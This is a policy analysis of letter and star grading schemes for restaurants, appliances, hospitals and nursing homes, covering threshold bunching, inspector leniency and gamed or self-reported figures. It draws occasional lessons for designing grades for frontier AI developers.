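San Diego uses the same cut-off for an A as Los Angeles. Of the 8,941 graded restaurants that Ho found in the county's records in November 2011, eight had a B, none had a C, and the rest had an A. Among all establishments with a score, including some that received no letter, 703 had exactly 90 points and two had 89.

Some restaurants may have aimed only for 90. Restaurants could also pay for a new inspection after a bad result, and about a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A within a day. But far too few paid for one to account for the gap between 703 and two, and Ho suspects that inspectors' discretion explains much of it. An inspector often has to decide whether to deduct two points or four for a dirty surface. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that the inspector usually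 issued a warning instead. A former inspector later told NBC 7 San Diego about "mercy A's" for restaurants that had earned a high B but could fix a violation on the spot.

The scores still contained useful information that the letter grades did not show. Among restaurants with an A, those that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of doing so again at their next routine inspection, while those that scored below 95 had a 47% chance of reaching 95.

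NBC 7 San Diego found a similar pattern in nearly 35,000 routine inspections from 2014 onwards. Inspectors gave 34,648 A's, 100 B's and 11 C's, and ordered 161 closures. Closures outnumbered B's and C's combined, so the minimum standard singled out more restaurants than the lower grades did.

How many restaurants get an A also depends on how many points a county deducts for each violation. In the same analysis, 99.2% of inspections in San Diego, which deducts four points for a major violation, scored 90 or above, compared with 57.5% in Santa Clara County, which deducts eight. San Diego used to deduct eight as well. Lowering the cut-off also produces more A's without any restaurant having to become cleaner. Ho reports that Louisville, Kentucky, lowered the score needed for an A from 93 to 90 in January 2011, and to 85 that September.

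San Diego's health department told NBC 7 San Diego that the large number of A's meant the system was working. A spokesman said an A showed that a restaurant substantially complied with the rules, and that the letters were "not analogous to the grades issued in school". If so, San Diego's letters amount to a pass/fail scheme, although a restaurant that falls short of an A can stay open with a B.

### New York: varied grades, unreliable scores

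New York City introduced letter grades in July 2010. Its inspectors add points for violations, so lower scores are better. A restaurant with 13 points or fewer gets an A, one with 14 to 27 gets a B, and one with 28 or more gets a C. Grades varied more than in San Diego, with only about 61% of the restaurants inspected each month receiving an A. But in Ho's analysis, a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted how clean it would be later.

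Ho's main explanation is that the scoring rules were too complicated to apply consistently. Under the 2005 rules, inspectors assigned most violations to one of several levels of severity. If chicken wings and rice were both too cool, the restaurant got eight points, and if roast beef was too cool as well, it got nine. The city was supposed to assign inspectors to restaurants at random, but an audit of the 2008 fiscal year, before letter grades were introduced, found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50. Under the later grading scale, those averages would be a good B and a very bad C.

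The city also gave restaurants several ways to avoid displaying a poor grade. A restaurant that missed an A at its first inspection had another about a month later, and only the second result counted. If it missed again, it could display a "grade pending" card until a hearing, and most did. Almost none of the restaurants inspected in December 2011 had a B or C in the window by the end of that month. According to a newspaper report that Ho cites, several pizzerias and a bagel shop avoided grading by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers.

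After the first year, the city announced that restaurants were improving between inspections. Among those whose first score was in the B range, 38% earned an A on the second visit. Ho points out that 39% of all restaurants had earned an A on the first visit, so the same improvement would have appeared if inspectors had assigned grades at random. The share of restaurants holding an A also rose over time, even though the share of inspections that ended in an A stayed flat. The city returned sooner to restaurants with bad scores, so bad grades didn't last as long as good ones, and that alone could explain the rise.

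Ho found no discernible effect of grading on foodborne illness in New York, but he did find that inspectors spent time settling the grades of lower-risk restaurants instead of visiting the most hazardous ones. The same staff enforce the minimum standard and assign the grades above it, and a restaurant unhappy with its B has more reason to demand their attention than a dangerous one does. An AI regulator with few qualified evaluators could face the same problem if developers contested their grades.

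### Inspectors at the cut-off

Either restaurants or inspectors could be responsible for a cluster of scores at 90. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, found a way to distinguish between these explanations in Los Angeles, using 140,163 inspections from October 2014 to September 2016. Most violations have a fixed penalty, but for eleven, the inspector deducts two or four points depending on severity.

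Suppose an inspector finds one of these eleven violations in a restaurant that has already lost seven points. Deducting two points leaves it with 91 and an A, while deducting four leaves it with 89 and a B. A second restaurant, which has lost only four points, would end up with 94 or 92 and get an A either way. Makofske found that restaurants whose letter depended on the choice were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, although restaurants like the second are slightly cleaner and, if anything, should get it more often.

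Restaurants skilfully aiming for 90 could not easily produce this pattern, because it held for all eleven violations, including poor handwashing, which costs almost nothing to fix and is easy for staff to avoid while an inspector is watching. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got an A in this way did so only once in the two years, which suggests that they were not repeating a strategy. Makofske estimates that inspectors adjusted as many as 5,921 scores to improve a letter grade, or 4.2% of all inspections but more than a quarter of those in which the inspector's choice could change the grade.

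After a newspaper group reported that restaurants with serious violations were getting high grades, Los Angeles County officials proposed that no restaurant with two major violations should keep an A, according to Pasadena Now. Two major violations took off only eight points, so an otherwise clean restaurant still scored 92, an A. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016) introduced a further three-point deduction for two or more major violations, which lowered that restaurant's score to 89, a B. It also introduced a seven-point deduction for each closure over sewage, vermin or a lack of water. Full enforcement began in January 2017.

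The new rule also gave inspectors a reason to be lenient. Under the old rules, a restaurant with one definite major violation and another that could count as major or minor would have scored 92 or 94, an A in both cases. Under the new ones, it scores 89 and loses the A if the inspector calls the second violation major, but scores 94 and keeps it if the inspector calls it minor. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared inspections where the rule had put a letter at stake with very similar ones where it had not. He estimates that the new stakes made inspectors 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 30%, for example, would rise to about 44%.

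Not all inspectors behaved this way, and those who did were generally the stricter ones. Invented figures show how this can happen.

| | Chooses the smaller deduction when the letter is safe | Chooses it when a letter is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector who responds to the letter | 30% | 60% |
| Inspector who does not | 70% | 70% |

The first inspector is biased, because the restaurant's grade affects how severely they record a violation. The second is consistent, but only because they record most violations as minor whatever the consequences. Even when a letter grade is at stake, the first inspector records more violations as serious than the second does. Makofske's comparisons likewise suggest that the inspectors who respond most to letter grades may be the more reliable reporters overall. A county that dismissed every inspector whose scores shifted at the grade cut-off could therefore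 end up with a more lenient workforce.

Displaying the score instead of a letter might work better. Makofske's earlier paper attributes the problem to displaying letters. If the window card showed the score, the two points between 89 and 91 would matter about as much as any other two, and a restaurant would have less to gain from a lenient inspector. Neither of his papers tests this remedy, but the reasoning applies to any grade that depends on an evaluator's judgement, as much of an AI safety assessment would. Makofske was able to detect leniency by comparing tens of thousands of restaurants. It would be harder to detect in frontier AI, where a scheme would cover only a handful of developers.

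### What customers did with the grades

Leniency matters to restaurants because customers respond to the letters. Jin and Leslie tracked individual restaurants' sales through confidential tax records. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once it had to display a card, revenue rose by 5.7% for a restaurant with an A and by 0.7% for one with a B, and fell by about 1% for one with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the difference between an A and a B was worth roughly $13,000. That gives restaurants an incentive both to clean their kitchens and to argue with inspectors over two points. Many restaurants also have leases that require them to keep an A, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Los Angeles Gets Tough With Health Inspection Scores*.

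Where customers see the information also matters. Dai and Luca's *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, measured the effect of showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to receive another. Louisville had posted inspection scores on the city's website since 2009. Independent restaurants there became significantly cleaner after the scores also appeared on Yelp in 2013, according to Makofske (2017).

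These responses all concern grades that restaurants could not hide from customers. Maricopa County in Arizona made its grades voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with poor results tended not to disclose their grades. But among restaurants that qualified for an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it than the weaker ones, so a missing grade was not a reliable sign of poor hygiene. Bederson and colleagues think that the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they did not need them, while the weaker A's and better B's used theirs to stand out.

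## Energy labels for appliances: the EU's A to G scale and Energy Star

A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter, so an energy grade leaves much less to an inspector's discretion than a restaurant grade does. Appliances also allow a nearly side-by-side comparison of tiered and binary labels. The European Union grades refrigerators from A to G, while the US government offers a single voluntary mark, Energy Star, which a model either earns or doesn't. The EU and the US also both set minimum standards that keep the least efficient models off the market.

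### How the letters filled up

A refrigerator's EU class depends on its Energy Efficiency Index, which is its yearly electricity use as a percentage of a reference figure for its type and size. The table shows the current cut-offs from *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025), a University of Warsaw working paper. The last column applies them to an imaginary refrigerator with a reference figure of 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

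| Class | Index | Yearly use if the reference is 200 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 41 | Below 82 kWh |
| B | 41–51 | 82–102 kWh |
| C | 51–64 | 102–128 kWh |
| D | 64–80 | 128–160 kWh |
| E | 80–100 | 160–200 kWh |
| F | 100–125 | 200–250 kWh |
| G | 125 or more | 250 kWh or more |

Each class has an upper limit about 25% higher than the class before it. In the example, a model that uses 159 kWh gets a D and one that uses 161 gets an E, although the difference costs the owner less than a euro a year. But the label also gives consumption in kWh, so a careful buyer can see how close the two are. Because the reference figure depends on size, a large refrigerator can get a better letter than a small one that uses less electricity.

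Refrigerators sold in the EU have carried letter grades for energy efficiency since 1995. By 2006, about two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were in class A, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers about the rescaled EU energy labels and ecodesign measures*. A 2010 directive added A+, A++ and A+++ above A instead of raising the cut-offs, and the refrigerator label dropped E, F and G to keep the number of classes at seven.

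After 2014, the EU's minimum standard barred the sale of refrigerators rated below A+, but the label still showed the lower classes (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021, *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label*). An A+ refrigerator bought in 2015 therefore had a green arrow on its label even though it belonged to the worst class on the market.

This was not grade inflation as defined earlier, because the higher letters stood for lower electricity use. Schleich, Durand and Brugger, in *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances*, studied the tougher minimum standards and new label classes of 2010 and 2011. They estimate that the two together raised the market share of refrigerators and fridge-freezers rated A+ or better by about 15 to 38 percentage points across eight EU countries. (Their estimate is for the combined effect, so it can't show how much the label contributed.)

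### The 2021 rescaling and the next one

In 2017 the EU adopted Regulation 2017/1369, which abolished the A+, A++ and A+++ classes. New labels for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions appeared in shops in March 2021, with class A left empty. A refrigerator that had been A+++ could become anything from B to F. The formula for the index also changed, so old grades can't simply be converted to new ones.

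The regulation is meant to stop the top of the scale from filling up so quickly again. When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the cut-offs so that it expects no products to be in class A at the start and most models to take at least ten years to get there. The Commission must review a label for possible rescaling if it expects further technological progress and estimates that either 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A or 50% are in classes A and B together.

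Washing machines filled class A well ahead of schedule. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 90% of the washing machine models registered in the EU's product database had reached class A within six years of the 2019 revision. The triggers for rescaling depend on units sold, not models registered, and suppliers do not have to report their sales, so the Commission needs other data to apply them. Still, with 90% of models in class A, it would be surprising if that class made up less than 30% of sales. By contrast, a quarter of electronic displays are in class G, the lowest class, probably in part because buyers and manufacturers like large, sharp screens.

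Reaching a trigger only starts a review, and reviews are slow. The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from review to publication, and most reached shops two years after that. At that pace, a new washing machine label would take six or seven years, about as long as the current one took to fill up. By June 2026 the Commission had revised six of the 15 existing labels and introduced two new ones, while eight revisions had missed legal deadlines in 2023 or 2025. The European Commission's *Energy efficiency omnibus regulation proposal* (2026) would amend the regulation, with the general aim of cutting administrative costs. A grading scheme for frontier AI could not work on this timetable, because several generations of models would be released and replaced during a single review.

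Some evidence supports rescaling. The Commission cites a finding by Faure and colleagues that people were willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators under the rescaled label than under the old one. Showing both labels together, as happens during the four-month changeover, had no such effect.

### Designing to the Energy Star line

Three schemes cover American refrigerators. A federal minimum standard limits how much electricity a model may use, given its size and features. Since 1979, a compulsory yellow label called EnergyGuide has given detailed figures, which now include the model's yearly consumption and estimated running cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added Energy Star in 1992 for buyers who don't want to study the figures. Until 2004, a full-size refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the minimum standard allowed to earn the star. The requirement then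 rose to 15% less, and to 20% less in April 2008.

*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that the refrigerators on sale in the US between 2003 and 2011 were bunched at two levels of efficiency, one just meeting the minimum standard and the other just meeting the Energy Star requirement. Each manufacturer tended to make both kinds, so the pattern did not come from a split between good and bad manufacturers. The EPA usually announced a stricter Energy Star requirement a year before it took effect. Manufacturers brought out models that met it within that year and discontinued the old ones after it took effect.

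The refrigerators at the Energy Star line were really better, unlike many of the restaurants with exactly 90 points. Models that never qualified for the star averaged 615 kWh a year, while those that met the 2008 requirement averaged 504, despite being slightly larger. Between revisions, the share of models at the bare minimum also tended to shrink as the group at the star grew.

Few refrigerator models exceeded the Energy Star requirement unless a stricter one was on the way. This is what Xiao's model predicts for a pass mark. Houde's explanation is similar. If enough buyers look only for the star, a manufacturer earns little from extra efficiency. He also raises the possibility that manufacturers hold back improvements to persuade the EPA to set an easier requirement next time. That could happen under any scheme in which the regulator bases the next cut-off on what producers have already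 achieved.

The bunching was less precise for dishwashers and clothes washers, which have to meet requirements for both energy and water. Clothes washers bunched at the Energy Star requirement in 2005 and 2006, but in later years certified models tended to exceed it. Houde suspects that manufacturers find it harder to hit two targets exactly than one.

Letter grades give manufacturers more thresholds to aim for than a single cutoff does. According to the Commission's summary, a 2025 study of EU labels by Anne Kesselring found that the labels influenced buyers' choices. As more producers began to offer models in the higher classes, prices in those classes fell, which benefited buyers and encouraged further innovation.

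### What buyers do with a star

Houde found that the star raised refrigerator prices by 1% to 6% across all his comparisons. When the requirement rose in April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models sold by one large American retailer lost the star, although the machines had not changed. He estimates that their list prices fell by 2% to 6% relative to other models, and the prices customers paid by 1% to 3%. The recession that year makes these figures less certain, but he found a similar pattern in 50 pairs of refrigerators that were identical apart from their electricity use and, in most cases, the star. The retailer's markup was one to three percentage points higher on the certified models.

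The buyers behind those averages differ widely. An earlier paper, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018), used the same retailer's sales to estimate how many customers used each kind of information, without surveying them. If purchases shift towards efficient models where electricity is expensive, some buyers must be considering running costs, and if a model's sales drop when it loses its star, some must be relying on the star.

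| Household income | Consider running costs | Rely on the star | Ignore energy use | What those who rely on the star would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are in addition to the value of the electricity a certified model saves. Houde thinks these buyers may enjoy helping the environment, or may mistake the star for a sign of general quality. The second explanation is at least plausible, since his later paper shows that certified refrigerators were also more likely to have stainless steel doors and ice makers.

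Houde then simulated the same market without the star. Some of the people who had relied on it would look at running costs instead and choose better. The average buyer would be better off by about $5 to $12, or by $3 at most if the star had no appeal beyond the energy savings. These are tiny sums for a purchase of around $1,300. The simulation keeps products and prices fixed, so it leaves out the star's main achievement, getting manufacturers to build more efficient refrigerators. Still, it shows that a simple certificate can displace better information already on the product. The same could happen to the detailed safety reports that some AI developers publish if a single mark appeared beside them.

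Houde suggests that a letter grade like Europe's would be a natural improvement, but he mentions a study of Swiss cars in which only those rated A sold at a higher price. Buyers there seem to have treated the seven-letter scale as pass/fail.

European refrigerator buyers distinguish between the letter grades. Doganoglu and colleagues estimate that, compared with a G, a Belgian buyer would pay €132 more for an F, €229 more for an E, €336 more for a D and €407 more for a C. The order was the same in France and Germany, while Polish buyers valued a D slightly above a C. A and B models were too rare to include.

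Buyers also say they use the label. For its 2026 report, the Commission drew on a survey of 20,073 people in ten EU countries who had recently bought a labelled product. More than 90% found the label easy to understand, and 62% said they had used its main energy information. That second share was around 90% among recent buyers of large household appliances who had seen the label.

But buyers who use a label can still give energy costs too little weight. Doganoglu and colleagues calculated how much buyers would pay up front to avoid one euro of electricity costs over a refrigerator's 15-year life. The amount was 34 cents under the old label and 47 under the new one in Belgium, 38 and 42 in France, 55 and 60 in Germany, and 82 and 79 in Poland. The clearer scale helped a little in three of the four countries, but buyers in all four still underestimated or ignored part of the cost.

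### Who checks the figures

For most EU appliances, the manufacturer works out the energy class and declares it. Only boilers need third-party certification. National authorities are supposed to check the declarations afterwards, but a laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. The Commission counts 3,147 in-depth inspections between 2017 and the end of 2025, while its database holds around two million models.

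In a joint project, 24 national authorities examined six groups of products, including tumble driers and air conditioners. They found problems with the label or paperwork for 82% of the products they checked in shops and 97% of those they checked online. Of the 265 products they sent to a laboratory, 43% had energy-performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The authorities picked products they expected to fail, so the rates across the whole market are probably lower, though by an unknown amount. The Commission considers national enforcement insufficient.

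Energy Star had a similar weakness. For most of its history, a manufacturer could certify its refrigerators by sending the EPA a list of qualifying models. In January 2010 the EPA withdrew the star from 21 refrigerator models because two manufacturers had understated their electricity use. Houde attributes the understatement to a problematic testing procedure. The EPA learned of the discrepancy only after a competitor noticed and reported it.

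The list prices of models that lost the Energy Star label fell by about 6% relative to those that kept it, and stayed down. The prices customers paid fell by 1% to 4% and recovered after about 12 weeks. If these price drops were the only penalty for being caught, they were a weak deterrent, though Houde's figures do not include any fines or lost sales.

The same year, after government auditors found the programme too lenient, the EPA began to require independent testing. Manufacturers objected to the cost, and by 2022 the programme used third-party certification for some technologies or manufacturers and self-reported lists for others. The first Trump administration proposed to replace the programme's federal funding with a licence fee on manufacturers. Houde calculated that such a fee could easily pay for the programme, but that buyers would bear almost all of it through higher prices.

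### Better labels against stricter minimums

Doganoglu and colleagues compared the 2021 label with two alternatives, a stricter minimum standard and a system of fees and rebates. They used monthly refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022, reported by a sample of retailers that covered about 87% of the market.

Refrigerators sold in these countries became more efficient after the new label arrived. Allowing for size and features, their average electricity use fell by 3.3% to 4.2% between March 2021 and December 2022. Doganoglu and colleagues do not attribute the fall to the label, because there was no comparison group without it, electricity prices rose sharply over the same period, and the method of measuring consumption had changed.

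Instead, they used the sales data to build a model of the market, estimating how buyers weigh price, running costs and other features, and what each refrigerator costs to make. They then changed one policy at a time in the model and calculated which refrigerators people would buy once manufacturers had adjusted their prices.

The simulated label gave each refrigerator on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old scheme, the letter it would have had under the new scheme. The simulated stricter minimum replaced every F and G model with an otherwise identical E model that cost more to make. The fees and rebates depended on how a refrigerator's running costs compared with the average. In Belgium, where buyers ignored 53 cents of every euro of future electricity costs, a refrigerator that would cost €100 more than average to run carried a €53 fee, and one that would cost €100 less earned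 a €53 rebate. A higher version added 15 cents per euro for the climate damage from generating the electricity.

The table shows the change in average electricity use per refrigerator sold.

| Policy | Belgium | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | −1.8% | −0.7% | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| Fees and rebates for the costs buyers ignore | −4.7% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −1.8% |
| Fees and rebates that also cover climate damage | −6.0% | −4.5% | −6.0% | −3.2% |
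| No F or G models | −12.7% | −15.5% | −9.6% | −13.5% |
| Price increase from banning F and G | 8.7% | 9.4% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Banning refrigerators rated F and G saved between four and 22 times as much electricity as the new label. The ban was also the only policy that noticeably raised refrigerator prices, because it removed the cheapest models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label. It assumes that manufacturers would upgrade every F and G model to an E under the ban but improve nothing under the label, although Houde's study of refrigerators shows that manufacturers readily redesign products to reach a line that buyers care about. The ban was also extremely strict, since F and G models made up 42% of sales in Germany, 58% in Belgium, 60% in Poland and 74% in France in March 2021. A regulator that banned only the worst tenth of refrigerators would save much less energy.

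Still, other evidence also suggests that minimum standards account for most of the savings. The Commission estimates that labels and minimum standards together cut the average household's energy bill by about €317 in 2024, and attributes only 27% of the savings to labels. The increase in prices may not last. Brucal and Roberts studied American washing machines and refrigerators and concluded that minimum standards had at worst a negligible effect on buyers' welfare and at best lowered prices and improved quality. They also found that the standards encouraged innovation.

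A minimum standard affects even buyers who never look at the label. In Houde's data, that group included more than a quarter of the richest buyers and nearly half of the poorest. A standard also protects people other than the buyer, who bear part of the harm from an inefficient refrigerator through emissions. Even a buyer who understands the label perfectly has no financial reason to consider that harm.

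The label can still make a stricter minimum easier to introduce. It gives manufacturers a reason to sell more efficient models before the law requires them, and a regulator considering a ban on class F can check the database to see how many models already reach class E or better.

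## Star ratings for hospitals and nursing homes

Restaurants and refrigerator makers care about grades mainly because their customers do. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) had little reason to worry about customers when the government began rating them with stars in 2001. Taxes paid for treatment, and the government did not encourage hospitals to compete. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) reports that about three-quarters of hospitals' contracts paid the same amount unless patient numbers were far from the plan. Hospitals still responded strongly to the ratings, because a chief executive could lose their job over a bad one.

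### Targets, stars and dismissals in England

NHS trusts are public bodies that each run a group of hospitals, an ambulance service or some other kind of care. Each year until 2005, a trust received between zero and three stars. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) explains that a hospital trust's rating depended mostly on nine "key targets", six of which concerned waiting times. The other three were a balanced budget, clean hospitals and better working lives for staff. A trust that failed on its key targets could get no stars. To get three stars, a trust also needed good results on a "balanced scorecard" of about 40 further measures.

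One key target set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, and the government tightened it every year. The limit was 18 months at the end of March 2001 and 15 months a year later. It then fell to 12 months and to nine, and was due to reach six by the end of 2005.

Twelve NHS trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars won public praise and "earned autonomy", which meant less central control and the freedom to keep certain surpluses. Besley and colleagues describe the earlier incentives as perverse, because the NHS had ignored success and rewarded failure. Those incentives continued in Wales, where people believed a hospital with long waits would get extra money.

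Wales and Scotland had much the same health policies as England until 1999, when the UK government handed control to new administrations in each country. Neither introduced star ratings. Researchers could therefore compare the change in England with the change in Wales or Scotland over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007) and extended the comparison in their 2008 paper. Besley and colleagues compared England with Wales.

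| Compared with | Measure | Estimated effect in England |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | People waiting more than six months | Down about 20% |
| Scotland | People waiting 12 months or more | Down nearly 60% |
| Scotland | Average wait of patients who got treatment | 13 days shorter |
| Wales | People waiting nine to 12 months, typical trust | Down 67% |
| Wales | People waiting beyond the 12-, 15- and 18-month limits, typical trust | Down to zero |

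Health spending per person rose at a similar rate in England and Wales, so extra money does not explain the difference between them. Spending may have risen faster in England than in Scotland, which is why Propper and colleagues tried to allow for it in their estimates.

A target without consequences seems to have achieved much less. From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000, according to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The target began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service had reached nearly 70%.

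The stars combined publicity with a threat to managers' jobs, so none of these comparisons can show how much each contributed. Besley and colleagues cite reviews of American health care in which publishing results often had little effect on its own, which suggests that the threat mattered. They also cite limited research suggesting that hospitals respond to public embarrassment if the ranking is simple, widely read and sure to be repeated.

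### How trusts met the targets

Some trusts improved their figures without improving care. An official study found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show how this made times bunch at the limit, much as San Diego's restaurant scores bunch at exactly 90 points. The trusts also had some control over which calls counted, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

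Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Under a separate target, hospitals had to give patients a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and some complied by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been dealt with in that time.

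The worst harm Bevan and Hood report occurred in care that no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments for existing ones. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and this figure is probably an underestimate.

Nobody knows how common such practices were, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Bevan and Hood collected studies in which between 7% and 33% of organisations appeared to be gaming the system. They raise the possibility that the government preferred not to check, since it wanted to announce good results as much as the trusts did.

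Long waits did fall, though. The 13-day reduction that Propper and colleagues found comes from patients who actually received treatment, and English hospitals treated more planned cases over the period, so creative record-keeping cannot account for all of it. They found no apparent loss of emergency care and no drop in quality. Hospitals did take some patients off the waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, but on the quality measures available this did not seem to damage anyone's health. (A national average could easily miss 25 people at one eye clinic.)

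Researchers disagree about whether the targets made patients with shorter waits wait longer. Besley and colleagues found some evidence that English hospitals at first reordered patients to meet particular targets, which raised the average wait. *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, a University of Bristol summary of work by Bevan and Wilson, describes hospitals concentrating each year on the people who might breach that year's limit or the next, to the detriment of people who had waited much less. Propper and colleagues looked for such reordering and found none. The disagreement may come partly from the data, since Besley and colleagues counted people still on the list, while Propper and colleagues measured the waits of those who had left it for treatment.

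The stars were a poor guide to medical quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. A service could be excellent in a trust with no stars or scandalously bad in a trust with three.

### The rankings of 2025

England resumed publishing rankings in September 2025, this time every quarter. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 on a range of measures. The average helps to place the trust in one of four segments, and trusts with better averages rank higher within each segment. A trust in financial deficit cannot rise above segment 3.

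The pressure again falls mainly on managers. Top trusts may get more freedom, and persistently weak ones can expect prompt intervention. One aim is to help patients choose, but NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, points to research in which few patients chose their hospital at all. Those who did relied mostly on their family doctor's advice or past experience.

Under the old star ratings, missing a few waiting-time targets could be enough to give a trust a low rating. The new rankings give more weight to the average across measures, which should weaken the incentive to meet a single target by any means. But an average of unrelated measures is hard to interpret. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between how hospitals rank on emergency waits and how they rank on waits for planned treatment or cancer diagnosis. It also objected that a single rank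 can cover many sites. One Manchester trust, for example, runs ten hospitals. Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) criticised the rankings for omitting many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival.

NHS England itself gives the example of a trust in the top segment that does very well on many measures and badly on several others. Its results are so mixed that the margin of error around its average runs from 1.4 to 2.6, and it could rank anywhere from third to 90th. Small differences can also move trusts between segments. HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment* reported that 38 trusts changed segment in a single quarter, although very few had a significant change in their score. Managers can learn little from such a change but may still be held accountable for it.

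The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identified flaws in the design of the tables. According to a summary by TRFT Library & Knowledge Service, it concluded that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent to give a meaningful picture. It is too early to say whether they have improved care. NHS England asked readers to treat even the last results for 2025–26 with caution, and year-on-year comparisons become possible only with the 2026–27 figures.

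### Nursing homes that reported their own quality

American nursing homes do compete for customers. At a congressional hearing in 2007, Senator Ron Wyden asked why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, responded by rating nursing homes from one to five stars.

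*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) describes how the nursing home rating system first worked. Government-certified inspectors visited each home and gave it one to five stars. The home then reported its own staffing levels and figures on residents' health, each of which also earned one to five stars. A five in either self-reported category added a star to the inspectors' rating, and a one in either took a star away. A home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore advertise five if its self-reported figures earned five stars in both categories.

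In California, nursing homes with an overall rating of three stars made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, compared with $16.88 for homes with five stars. For a full home of 87 residents, the average size in the study, the difference is about $205,000 a year. The ratings may not have caused all of that difference, since better homes may be more profitable for other reasons, but owners had an obvious motive to seek higher ratings.

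Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars rose from about 40% to 60% for residents' health and from 35% to 55% overall. To find out whether care had improved or homes had learned what to report, Han and colleagues compared the self-reported stars of 1,219 Californian homes with two sources the homes did not control.

The first comparison was with inspection results. Inspectors ought to notice if a home really has more staff and healthier residents, but the correlation between self-reported and inspection stars in the same year was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with the next year's inspection was slightly negative. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because inspectors also look at things other than staffing and health statistics.

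Han and colleagues also checked the ratings against complaints to the state. Among homes with the same inspection rating, they tested whether those that had raised their overall rating through self-reports drew fewer complaints. They found no significant difference in three of four comparisons. The exception was homes with four stars from the inspectors. Complaints are a crude measure, since one about a fatal error counts the same as one about a dirty floor, but they tracked the inspection ratings more closely than the overall ratings.

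Estimating how many homes inflated their figures is harder. Han and colleagues identified a group of homes with no sign of inflation, meaning that their self-reports had not raised their rating and they had relatively few complaints. They used this group to predict the highest rating that each of the other homes could plausibly deserve. In the suspect group, 184 of 3,033 yearly records (6%) exceeded the prediction. A less cautious version of the test flagged 12.5%. Larger homes, for-profit homes and those with the most to gain were more likely to be flagged. These percentages apply only to the suspect group, and being flagged does not prove that a home cheated.

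More direct evidence came from a 2021 New York Times investigation. According to a summary by Advisory Board (2021), a health-care research firm, nursing homes had failed to report 40% of the residents who went to hospital after a fall in a period ending in 2015. Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors cited about 5,700 homes, more than a third of the country's total, for misreporting data on residents' wellbeing. Nearly 800 of them had high overall ratings. Even after the citations, federal auditors did not recheck everything else those homes had submitted.

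Starting in late 2014, CMS announced a series of reforms, one of which added payroll data to the staffing reports. Staffing numbers are harder to inflate on a payroll than on a form, because a home would have to falsify its accounts. Han and colleagues considered the reforms a clear improvement but thought the homes still controlled too much of their own ratings. Falls and bedsores have no similar check, because the staff who prevent them also record them. AI safety grades would have the same problem wherever they relied on a developer's own tests.

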